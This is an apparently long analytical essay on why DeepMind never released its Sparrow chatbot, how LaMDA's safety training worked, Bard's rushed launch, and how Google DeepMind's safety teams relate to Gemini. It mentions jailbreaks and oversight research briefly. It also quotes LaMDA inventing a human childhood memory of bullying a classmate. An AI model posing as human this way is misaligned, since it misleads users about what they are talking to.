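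Nobody at DeepMind seems to have given cost as a reason for holding Sparrow back, so this explanation is only an inference from the design. Cost might help explain why there was no mass launch, but it does little to explain why there was no private beta. DeepMind had already run Sparrow and its earlier versions for thousands of conversations with raters, and it could have kept a beta just as small.

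### Google's reputation

Mallaby offers a different explanation for why Google was slow to release chatbots. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that Google had working prototypes in 2022 but held them back because it worried that their invented answers would damage its reputation as a reliable source of information. Hassabis later conceded to Mallaby that the public had been much more tolerant of such mistakes than Google expected.

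The summary doesn't mention Sparrow or specify which prototypes Mallaby meant, so it is a reported explanation of Google's general caution, and applying it to Sparrow is an inference. Hassabis expressed a similar worry at the time. He told Fulterer that errors might not matter in a chatbot meant for entertainment, but asked how many errors people would accept from one that gave medical advice. He added that nobody could test a learning system completely. When Axios raised the suggestion that Google had waited for fear of undermining its search engine, Hassabis replied that it was a matter of "being responsible". It is hard for outsiders to tell whether Google was worried about harming users or embarrassing itself, because either worry would lead a company to hold back a chatbot that made things up.

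A launch under DeepMind's name might also have spared Google some of the embarrassment. The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* suggested that DeepMind could offer a commercial chatbot while Google protected its profitable search pages. This was outside speculation, but it shows that fear for Google's reputation could have been a reason to release Sparrow separately as well as a reason to keep it in the laboratory.

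### How far to trust later accounts

Mallaby had unusually good access. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that he had spent over 30 hours with Hassabis, interviewed about 100 other people and worked on the book for nearly four years. He was already meeting Hassabis when ChatGPT became popular, so some of his material dates from that period. He also said that Hassabis disliked one chapter, on DeepMind's long attempt to separate from Google, which suggests that Hassabis didn't control the book's contents.

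Some of the dates are unclear. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he saw Hassabis just after ChatGPT came out, and that Hassabis said OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn. *Book review*, a LessWrong post that quotes the book, places almost the same remark five months later. Hassabis may have used the line twice. Mallaby also said that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "immediately" ordered the two laboratories to merge. But Google announced the merger almost five months after ChatGPT's launch, and Hassabis told Patel in 2023 that it came out of discussions among several leaders.

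These small discrepancies give little reason to doubt that Google was worried about inaccurate answers. But an account whose dates may be off by several months can't establish what happened to Sparrow over a few months in early 2023. Executives also have some reason to remember being cautious, since it sounds better than having missed an opportunity.

The same problem affects Hassabis's remarks in 2026 that he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. He probably held something like this view at the time, since he argued against moving fast and breaking things in an interview with TIME before ChatGPT's launch. But the same article reported that he was considering a beta, and his general preference doesn't explain why DeepMind didn't go ahead with it.

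### One laboratory and one model

The merger fits the timing better. Axios repeated the plan for Sparrow in March, and Fortune (2023) reported that on 20 April Google combined the laboratories into what Pichai called "one focused team". Hassabis told Patel that July that even a company of Google's size had to choose its bets carefully, and that the merger would let the two groups "deduplicate some efforts". His example of the benefits was Gemini, which was to combine the best ideas from both.

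A separate DeepMind chatbot would have been an obvious duplicate to cut. Google already had Bard, and Sparrow's base model, Chinchilla, was from early 2022. To keep Sparrow going, DeepMind would have had to either improve an old model while building its replacement or move the Sparrow name to Gemini. Google intended Gemini for its own products anyway, and put it into Bard that December, as Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* reported.

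This explanation is an inference, because Hassabis didn't say which efforts overlapped. It also doesn't explain why Sparrow wasn't released before April. DeepMind may have lost interest in a separate beta when Google announced Bard in February, or even in January, when Hassabis was already talking about a Google product in Davos. Even if the merger ended the plan for Sparrow, the methods behind the chatbot could still be used. Hassabis said Gemini would draw on the best ideas from both laboratories, but he didn't say then whether those included Sparrow's rules.

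## Why Bard launched on LaMDA

While DeepMind was considering a private beta of Sparrow, Google was preparing Bard and chose its own conversational model, LaMDA, to run it. Google has publicly explained only why it used a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power, so more people could use it and send feedback. According to reporters, Google's researchers had worked on LaMDA and its predecessor for years, and executives had kept both from a general release but hurried in response to ChatGPT. LaMDA also had its own safety training, which Google had described eight months before DeepMind published Sparrow.

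### Twenty-two things LaMDA should never say

In its January 2022 paper on LaMDA, Google described models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. About half of their pretraining data was conversation from public forums. Making the models bigger did little to make them safer, since pretraining teaches a model of any size to imitate both the safe and unsafe parts of its data.

The researchers therefore used the AI Principles that Google published in 2018 to write a list of rules that LaMDA's replies should never break. The list has 22 entries under three headings. Ten are about harm, including medical claims, financial advice, explicit sexual descriptions and instructions for violent crime. Eight are about unfair treatment of groups, such as slurs or comparing people to animals. The last four are about misinformation and divisive opinions, including taking sides for or against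 a political candidate.

LaMDA had almost the same number of rules as Sparrow, but no rule against posing as a human, which Sparrow's rules prohibited. When asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, the safety-trained LaMDA replied that in first grade it had told a girl her hair looked like a Brillo pad, and that it was sorry. Google's researchers did warn that people might talk to such a system without knowing it was artificial, or think it had a personality.

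To get training data, Google had people hold about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, containing 48,000 turns. Some participants chatted about whatever they liked, some raised sensitive topics, and others tried to provoke unsafe replies. The participants were Google employees and paid crowdworkers, all in the United States. A separate pool of 116 American crowdworkers then judged LaMDA's replies, and three of them checked each one. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three cleared it on every objective.

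By this standard, 41,810 of the 48,348 replies, or 86%, were safe. Based on the raters' labels, 5,570 replies fell under harm, 2,560 under bias and 1,260 under misinformation, and some fell under more than one.

### One model to write and to grade

Google used these labels to train LaMDA to grade replies as well as write them. A training example for grading contained a conversation, a reply, the name of an attribute such as "unsafe", and a 0 or 1 for the raters' verdict, which LaMDA learned to predict. It could then grade its own drafts with little extra computation, because it had already processed the conversation and the reply while writing and needed only a few more tokens to produce a grade.

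The researchers also used the grades to choose better training examples. They had LaMDA grade 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that scored well on safety and quality, and fine-tuned the model to write similar replies.

When a user wrote something, LaMDA drafted several replies and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

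3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would apply that label. A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict what came before. A specific one couldn't serve equally well in dozens of other conversations, and an interesting one is likely to catch someone's attention. The researchers gave sensibleness triple weight because that worked well in practice.

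Some invented numbers show what the threshold does. Suppose a user asks how to hotwire a car, and LaMDA drafts both instructions and a suggestion to call a locksmith. The instructions score 0.95 for sensible, 0.90 for specific and 0.80 for interesting, for a weighted total of 4.55. The locksmith reply scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, for a weighted total of 3.50. If the threshold is 0.80 and the instructions have a predicted safety of 0.30, LaMDA discards them before the ranking starts, despite their higher total.

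Further fine-tuning trained LaMDA to check facts. Crowdworkers looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found. LaMDA learned to do the same with a search system, a calculator and a translator. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft claimed she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was largely over before her first solo exhibition. After two searches, LaMDA dropped the claim and instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

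### LaMDA's safety scores

Google tested the models on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke them. Separately, it measured what share of the replies that made claims about the world had support from authoritative sources.

| Model size | Safe replies, pretraining only | Safe replies, after fine-tuning | Supported claims, pretraining only | Supported claims, after fine-tuning |
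|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning cut the largest model's unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%. It also made the smallest model safer on this test than an untuned model almost 70 times its size. The largest model's share of sensible replies rose from 80% to 92%, so the safety gain didn't come from making replies dull or evasive, at least on the quality measures.

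The test was fairly easy for LaMDA, though. Google took the test conversations from the same collection as the training data, so the attacks resembled ones LaMDA had trained on. The researchers noted that most participants found common problems but missed rare ones.

A reply could also be bad without breaking a rule. When a user wrote that they were feeling depressed, the pretrained model suggested taking a walk, then calling a friend, then seeing a psychiatrist. The safety-trained LaMDA recommended watching stand-up comedy, and added that afterwards "you will forget about it". Google published this exchange among its examples and acknowledged that some fine-tuned replies were still problematic.

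### Combined labels and separate rules

The LaMDA and Sparrow teams both wrote rules, had people try to make the model break them, trained a model to predict raters' verdicts, and used those predictions to choose among draft replies. LaMDA's raters judged each safety objective separately, but the researchers merged the verdicts into a single safety label, so LaMDA learned to predict that a reply was unsafe without learning which rule it broke. Google's researchers called this "a key limitation" because it left little room to separate the objectives or give some more weight than others. Sparrow's rule model could estimate separately whether a reply broke each rule.

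LaMDA's simpler method was stricter than Sparrow's in one respect. Sparrow could choose an appealing draft even if it probably broke a rule. LaMDA's label marked a reply unsafe if it failed any objective, and LaMDA rejected any draft that fell below the safety threshold, however interesting it was. The disadvantage is that LaMDA also rejected safe drafts that it wrongly scored below the threshold, and developers wouldn't know which rule to fix.

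The larger difference between LaMDA and Sparrow is in their training. Google described only supervised fine-tuning for LaMDA, in which the model learned from fixed examples. Sparrow was trained with reinforcement learning, using scores given to its own responses. LaMDA used search to check a draft it had already written, while Sparrow added a search result to the conversation before answering.

LaMDA's 4.8% is the share of its replies that were unsafe, while Sparrow's 8% is the share of conversations in which it broke a rule, so the two aren't directly comparable. If each LaMDA reply had an independent 4.8% chance of being unsafe, about 22% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. That 22% isn't comparable with Sparrow's 8% either, because LaMDA's test counted violations of any objective, whereas Sparrow's counted only violations of the rule under attack. Sparrow's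 attackers could also change tactics during a conversation, while LaMDA replied to conversations that people had already written. Nobody seems to have published a test of both systems on the same attacks.

### The chatbots Google held back

Google did not give LaMDA a general release in 2022, despite its safety scores. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, traces the company's reluctance back several years. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020, said the team wanted at least a limited release, but Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

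Noam Shazeer, a Google Brain researcher, later joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the project LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives wouldn't allow a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked them to stay at Google, without promising to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, a chatbot company.

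Google came closer to a launch in 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it fired that year after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. He said Google considered releasing a version at its May conference but backed out when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. The article cites only Lemoine for this, and he is describing his own influence. Google said his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its data-security policies.

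The Journal's sources also said executives worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A Google spokesman replied that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons. He added that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

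LaMDA was in limited public testing by the time ChatGPT appeared. People outside Google who had tried its language models included the novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant built by Google researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that he soon decided it was of little use to him. Google had also been demonstrating LaMDA-like search tools internally since early 2022. So when Google's leaders decided they needed a chatbot quickly, several teams already knew LaMDA.

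### A small LaMDA, in a hurry

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Bloomberg reported in April 2023. Insurance Journal also ran the investigation, as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement about chatbots. This comes close to confirming that Google timed Bard's launch in response to ChatGPT.

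In the announcement, Pichai called Bard's model a lightweight LaMDA, "much smaller" than the full version, and said it would let Google serve more users and collect more feedback. He didn't give its size, but if it was as small as the 2-billion-parameter LaMDA, the same hardware could have generated almost 70 times as much text as with the largest LaMDA.

A small model is also quicker to retrain. Google had fine-tuned the largest LaMDA for 36 hours on 64 chips and the smallest for 3 hours on 16 chips, about one forty-eighth of the chip time. Quicker retraining would be useful to a company planning to improve its chatbot from users' feedback, though Pichai didn't mention this benefit.

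The 2022 results suggest what Google may have given up. The smallest fine-tuned LaMDA was only 1.4 percentage points behind the largest on safety, a gap that could be due to chance in a test of this size. But authoritative sources supported the claims in 53% of the smallest model's factual replies, against 73% for the largest. Bard used a newer version of LaMDA, so these figures may not apply to it. Still, people noticed inaccuracy first. Bard got a fact wrong in Google's February promotional clip, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* put the resulting fall in Google's value at $100 billion.

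Pichai explained why Google wanted a small model, but Google could have used one from another family. His announcement also mentioned PaLM, a separate Google language model. The most likely reason for choosing LaMDA is that Google had designed it for conversation and had already collected the ratings and run the trials that a chatbot needs. Google never said this, but it fits both the history and the short deadline.

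### Employees' objections

Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the public launch, and some were appalled. Bloomberg, which drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, saw screenshots in which one tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. A third said its scuba-diving answers "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee posted a message headed "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Almost 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

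The dispute reached Google's AI governance team, led by Jen Gennai, which reviewed new products against the company's principles. At a meeting in December, Gennai suggested that the team might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. In March, according to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm.

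In a statement to Bloomberg, Gennai disputed that the decision was hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She did not deny in the statement that the reviewers had advised against launching.

Bloomberg's evidence shows that Google launched Bard despite serious objections. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous Bard was, because the testers' examples don't give an error rate, Google has not published the risk evaluation, and it may have fixed some of the problems before the launch. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

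Accounts also differ on why Google called Bard an "experiment". Employees said Google's leaders thought the public would forgive an experiment's faults. Google's *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI* explains the label by saying that products based on language models can get things wrong, especially about breaking news. Both explanations could be true, because a label that warns users about mistakes also protects the company when they happen.

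Ethics staff told Bloomberg that managers had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products, and two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud and certain sensitive areas. Google replied that responsible AI was still a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers now asked for "Bard speed", which could mean starting and finishing the legal review of a new feature in a day.

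### Six weeks of outside testing

Google had promised to hold Bard to a high standard before releasing it widely, and Digital Trends' *Google is holding off on releasing its ChatGPT rival* reported in February that it was waiting for Bard to reach a "high bar for safety". Trusted testers had Bard for about six weeks, and on 21 March Google began admitting people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had signed up. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, said in The Guardian's *GOOGLE LAUNCHES BARD CHATBOT AS IT RUSHES TO CATCH UP* (2023) that Google felt it had "reached the limit of the testing phase".

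Google's launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), doesn't report how well Bard met that standard. Hsiao and Collins wrote that Google was using human feedback and evaluation to improve its systems. They named one guardrail, a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, meant to keep Bard helpful and on topic. They also warned that Bard could reproduce stereotypes and state falsehoods confidently, and gave an example in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. The post includes no safety rules, violation rates or comparisons of Bard with and without its safety training.

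SecurityInfoWatch reported that Google fine-tuned Bard with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 2022 LaMDA paper describes no reinforcement learning, so Google must have added it later. Because Bard used a different version of the model and different post-training, the paper's safety results can't be treated as results for Bard. The paper itself says that it presents a recipe for making LaMDAs and that production versions would come later.

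### Sparrow's methods and Google's silence

None of the launch material or reporting on Bard described here connects it to Sparrow. Their shared use of RLHF is weak evidence of a connection, and Google didn't say that Bard had any of Sparrow's more distinctive features, such as a separate model for checking rules. To check facts, Sparrow's raters had a passage of evidence next to the answer, while Hsiao and Collins pointed Bard's users to a "Google it" button that opened a search in a new tab.

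LaMDA's safety work has one documented link to DeepMind's, and it predates Sparrow. Google's researchers wrote that their safety objectives were consistent with a recent survey by DeepMind researchers of 21 risks from language models. Mia Glaese and Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the survey, later worked on Sparrow. LaMDA's developers were therefore reading DeepMind's safety research, but this doesn't show that they took their rules from it, or whether Bard's developers later adopted Sparrow's training methods.

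The strength of Google's silence as evidence that Bard used nothing from Sparrow depends on how likely Google was to disclose such use. If someone initially saw a 30% chance that Bard used something from Sparrow, the silence should lower that estimate to about 8% if Google would have disclosed it four times out of five, but only to about 26% if Google would have done so one time in five. The second case seems closer to the truth, because Google was sharing few details of how Bard worked and regarded its language models as valuable intellectual property.

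The way the work was organised is a better reason for doubt. Google opened Bard to the public a month before it announced the merger with DeepMind. It was in a rush, and LaMDA already had its own safety rules and rating data. Bard's developers could have borrowed from the Sparrow paper, but they had little need to rebuild their system around it.

### From LaMDA to PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro

Google moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2, a newer language model, on 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the public launch. On 6 December it began running Bard on a version of Gemini Pro fine-tuned for the chatbot.

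A new model has new weights and doesn't inherit the old one's fine-tuning, so Google had to train PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro separately to behave safely. It could have reused LaMDA's rules, the raters' labels or the feedback from Bard's early users. Feedback was one of the reasons Pichai had given for launching with a small model. Google had combined its two AI laboratories by the time it was deciding what to reuse for Gemini Pro.

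## Which teams do Gemini's safety training

After the merger, Google DeepMind kept safety training and long-term safety research in separate teams. One team trained the current Gemini models to follow safety policies. The other, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, worked on the risk that much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. For years it deliberately avoided the problems that Gemini's developers most wanted solved, so a Google DeepMind safety paper from that time may be unrelated to Gemini's training.

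### Two teams under one head

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), the fullest account of this arrangement, describes the AGI team as the laboratory's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The team was split into two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment studied how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors and how to understand a model from its internal workings. Frontier Safety worked on the Frontier Safety Framework and tested models for dangerous abilities.

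Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan also led the larger organisation it belonged to, which included two other groups. Gemini Safety did "safety training for the current Gemini models", and Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for serving people with different values and viewpoints. Dragan therefore oversaw both the long-term research and the safety training, but different people did the work.

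The AGI team had nearly doubled in size, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Much of its research was far from being used in a product. In one set of experiments, AI models debated a question and a weaker model judged which was right. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, weak judges did no better with the debate than without it. Another project studied how Chinchilla, the model underlying Sparrow, matches the correct answer to its letter in a multiple-choice test.

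The team's clearest contribution to Gemini at that point was running its dangerous-capability evaluations on Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. It considered the results for 1.5 good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. Shah and colleagues also mentioned that other Google teams were developing a method Farquhar had worked on with outside researchers for detecting invented answers, but they didn't say whether it was for Gemini.

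### Why the team changed its policy

According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the team avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. A person can usually tell whether a chatbot has insulted someone, but the team was more worried about systems whose work people would struggle to check. It wanted methods that might still work on AI far more capable than any human.

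By July 2026 the team had partly reversed this policy. Researchers in a new area called Deep Alignment were choosing projects that seemed likely to carry over to future systems, then working with Gemini's developers to get them into production. Shah and Farquhar thought a method that improves today's Gemini had a good chance of also working on the systems that will substantially speed up AI research, because current models were probably similar enough to those systems.

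They also thought some early choices might have lasting effects. For example, models now write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people check it, and today's training decisions could affect whether later models still do so. Finally, progress might be so fast that a near-future Gemini model would do the research that produces its successors, and the team wants to align that model before it starts.

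The last reason makes the old policy hard to defend for anyone who takes the possibility of such fast progress seriously, because a Gemini model would then be the system the team worries about. The argument that methods will carry over is more doubtful, because it depends on how closely future models resemble current ones, and nobody can check that yet.

The change did not affect all of the team's work. Most of the researchers working on oversight were still studying forms of debate, for instance, and others were proving theorems about what an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs. The new policy also isn't evidence that any particular project reached Gemini. Before the change, outsiders should have expected the team's alignment methods to be absent from Gemini, but if a Deep Alignment method is absent now, the team has either not finished it or failed to get it adopted.

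In 2024 Shah and colleagues were proud that their "small team led the Google-wide strategy" on severe risks. Two years later, many teams across Google shared this Frontier Safety work. Shah and Farquhar believed that the Frontier Safety Framework had been key to getting Google to develop safeguards well before it needed them. Their view is plausible evidence of the framework's influence, although they helped create the framework.

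### Teams moved in, and one moved out

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models, and put other responsibility staff in its central Trust and Safety department. That October, it moved the Gemini app team, then led by Sissie Hsiao, into Google DeepMind. This put the people who trained the models and the people who built the chatbot under Hassabis, which should have made it easier to coordinate Gemini's safety training with the app's filters.

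Dragan's next job may have mattered more than either move. By December 2025 she was co-leading Gemini's post-training, Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that produces a podcast, so the former head of safety had a say over all of that training. This is one of the strongest organisational links between the laboratory's safety research and Gemini's training, but it doesn't show which methods she brought.

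*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to the laboratory's leadership on 5 August 2026. Hassabis moved from chief executive to a strategic role as chairman, and Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, the title given in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California, to speed up work on Gemini, and some London staff were leaving.

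Gemini also lost both of its co-leads that day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that they were among four senior researchers leaving to found a startup called Discovery Loop: Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. Kavukcuoglu, who still ran the laboratory, had been a research adviser on Sparrow and was one of its authors.

Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people on the AI Responsibility team would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September, bringing them closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из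 DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that relies on reporting by Quartz.

Several members of the team worried that they would lose independence and access to DeepMind's developers. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, replied that its work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to the laboratory. She also said that publishing research would still be important. Google said it was bringing its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

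In 2024 Google had moved responsibility researchers into the laboratory to bring them closer to the model builders, but now it was moving testers away from the builders. This could make testing more independent, because testers outside the laboratory don't report to the people whose model might fail. But global affairs has an interest in presenting Google's models well to governments. Testers also need to know what the developers are changing, and may find out later if they work in a different department. King's assurances address testers' access more directly than their independence.

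### Rules, tests and launch decisions

Gemini's safety trainers work within a company-wide process. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes content policies on subjects such as child safety, suicide and self-harm, which apply to both models and products. The Gemini app also has its own additional guidelines. Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for Trust and Safety, wrote a foreword to the report, which weakly suggests that her department, outside Google DeepMind, has a large part in setting the policies.

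In 2024 Gemini Safety was responsible for training the models to behave safely. Several groups shared the testing. Developers test their own models during training, and people outside the development team run separate assurance evaluations for the reviewers who oversee releases. The AI Responsibility team examined weapons risks. The AGI team also tested for dangerous abilities and wrote the reports required by the Frontier Safety Framework, with help from other teams. For example, Shah said that a separate team had handled the persuasion tests.

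None of these groups has the final say over a launch. Google wrote that executives with expertise in responsible AI consider the test results, safeguards and risks before they decide. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team's role is advisory. If he thought something was wrong with a model, he would tell Dragan, and if she agreed, she would recommend to the next level up that Google not launch it. Pichai could overrule them. In a similar case, Bloomberg reported that Google launched Bard in 2023 even though reviewers had concluded it wasn't ready.

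Many of the podcast's listeners had asked whether the AGI team could veto a launch. Shah disliked the question because it assumed the team and the company were adversaries. He saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. He described a firmer rule for more ordinary harms. Before any launch, Google tests things like whether the model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". He gave no threshold, so outsiders can't tell how strict this rule is.

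In her new job, Dragan can respond to a warning by changing Gemini's training, which a head of safety without that authority could only ask for. But she also shares responsibility for finishing the model, so she has to weigh a warning from Shah against her other duties before it reaches anyone else.

### Shah on getting safety work adopted

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, and it came out in June 2026. Shah stressed that he was giving his own opinions, not Google's.

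Shah said his team had plenty of ideas and that the hard part was getting them into Gemini. The developers have to produce a single set of weights that meets perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and responding quickly. A change that improves safety can damage something unrelated. For example, a new set of training examples might make Gemini better at refusing dangerous requests but slightly worse at translation, and the developers might drop the examples without finding out why translation got worse. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time.

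Shah advised outside researchers to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He thinks the companies care about safety but everyone there is busy, so researchers should show exactly what to change and why it won't cause problems elsewhere. They should also talk to someone at the company before they start, offer a solution or a test, and use the simplest method that works. A method is much less likely to be adopted if it slows replies, needs a lot of computing power or requires several teams to change their systems. It is fairly easy to add new training data, tests and monitors, or to change filters.

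By these standards, Sparrow's eight drafts per reply would have been hard to adopt. The ratings its team collected for each rule would have been much easier to adopt, because Gemini's developers could have collected similar data without copying the rest of the system.

The team's hiring had changed too. Shah said it needed software engineers, and people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", more than it had a year or two earlier. So the shift towards production had begun at least seven months before Shah and Farquhar described it in their July summary.

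Shah said that for a time Google DeepMind didn't try to stop **jailbreaks**, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry, and it concentrated on protecting users from harm they hadn't asked for. It was working on jailbreaks by the time of the interview. If Shah is right, early Gemini models' vulnerability to jailbreaks doesn't show that DeepMind's research on training Sparrow against hostile users had failed, because the laboratory hadn't yet tried to apply it.

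Wiblin pressed Shah on how much Google DeepMind tells the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro for leaving out inconvenient information. One complaint was that the company had ruled out a dangerous level of hacking ability partly on the basis of a test whose scores it didn't publish. Shah replied that the test was good enough for the decision but still changing, and that publishing the scores would make comparisons with later results confusing. He said the report's main purpose was to record a formal judgement that the model was safe, not to let outsiders check that judgement. He would rather have independent auditors examine the evidence.

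Wiblin objected that people use today's reports to predict how a company will behave when its models become dangerous. Shah said they should judge companies on what improves safety, and he refused to spend his team's time on work that only signals concern. His worry about wasted effort is reasonable, but he was also unsure whether proper audits were possible in the current political climate. Without audits, outsiders have to rely heavily on the reports.

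Shah said Google is so cautious about describing its own practices that he finds its statements easier to believe than its competitors'. He works at Google, so he is not neutral. If he is right, a clear statement from Google that it uses a method deserves more weight, and its silence about a method is weaker evidence that it doesn't use it.

One reader of the transcript found Shah's optimism about alignment inconsistent. Shah had said that success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones, because current models don't yet pose the problems that worried him. The reader thought this should have made him more pessimistic, since today's alignment work might prove largely irrelevant. The July summary makes this objection more pressing, because Shah and Farquhar justified working on current models by saying that the results would probably carry over. The two positions are consistent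 if the results carry over to the next few generations of models but not necessarily to superhuman ones. Shah told Wiblin that his team usually plans for a period of three months to five years.

### Sparrow's authors after Sparrow

Three of Sparrow's 34 authors had senior roles on the first Gemini models. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu led the whole programme, and the contributor list in the Gemini 1.0 technical report names Mia Glaese, Sparrow's first author, as lead for human data. Glaese's role is the most relevant here because it was a chance to apply what the Sparrow team had learned about collecting people's judgements. However, the list names Jilin Chen, who was not a Sparrow author, as lead for safety.

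Several of Sparrow's researchers have since left Google. Glaese, Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz went to OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. They could have taken Sparrow's methods with them, but Google could have kept the data, the code and staff who knew how to use them.

Contributor lists become less informative as they get longer. Gemini 1.0's list has more than 900 names and Gemini 2.5's has more than 3,000, so Sparrow's 34 authors would make up only about 1% of the second list. Readers can't tell from the order of that list who did the most, because the first-name initials at the top spell a message that begins "Gemini models can think".

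A former Sparrow researcher on either list might have worked on something unrelated to safety, or might have persuaded colleagues that scoring every reply against 23 rules was not worth the effort. In the second case, Sparrow would have influenced Gemini's development, but nothing in Gemini would show it. An engineer who had never met the Sparrow team could also have read the paper and copied the rule model.

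Counting papers is no more reliable. Google wrote in 2025 that its risk research, published in over 300 papers, "directly informs" its launch tests and safeguards. The recent papers it selected included two on sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a model's internal activations into parts that people can interpret. Shah and Farquhar later reported that their team had tried these tools on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

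## What Gemini's technical reports disclose about safety fine-tuning

Google's technical reports are better evidence of which methods went into Gemini than job titles and author lists, because they describe the training itself. *Gemini* (2023) covers version 1.0, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers versions 2.0 and 2.5. Both describe the main steps of safety fine-tuning, and neither credits Sparrow for any of them. Google instead credits a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Gemini 2.5* also describes a reward that looks much like Sparrow's, but cites no source for it.

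Google has released newer models since then, starting with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and may train them differently.

### From policy to training example in Gemini 1.0

Safety training for Gemini 1.0 started from Google's content policies, which cover areas such as child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment, and dangerous content like guidance on making weapons. Google broke these down into about 20 types of harm. The number is close to Sparrow's 23 rules and LaMDA's 22, but the similarity may not mean much, because a Sparrow rule was a sentence that a rater could apply to a conversation, while Google used its harm types as categories for collecting requests. Google gave a few examples of these types, including hate speech and ungrounded medical advice, but did not publish the full list.

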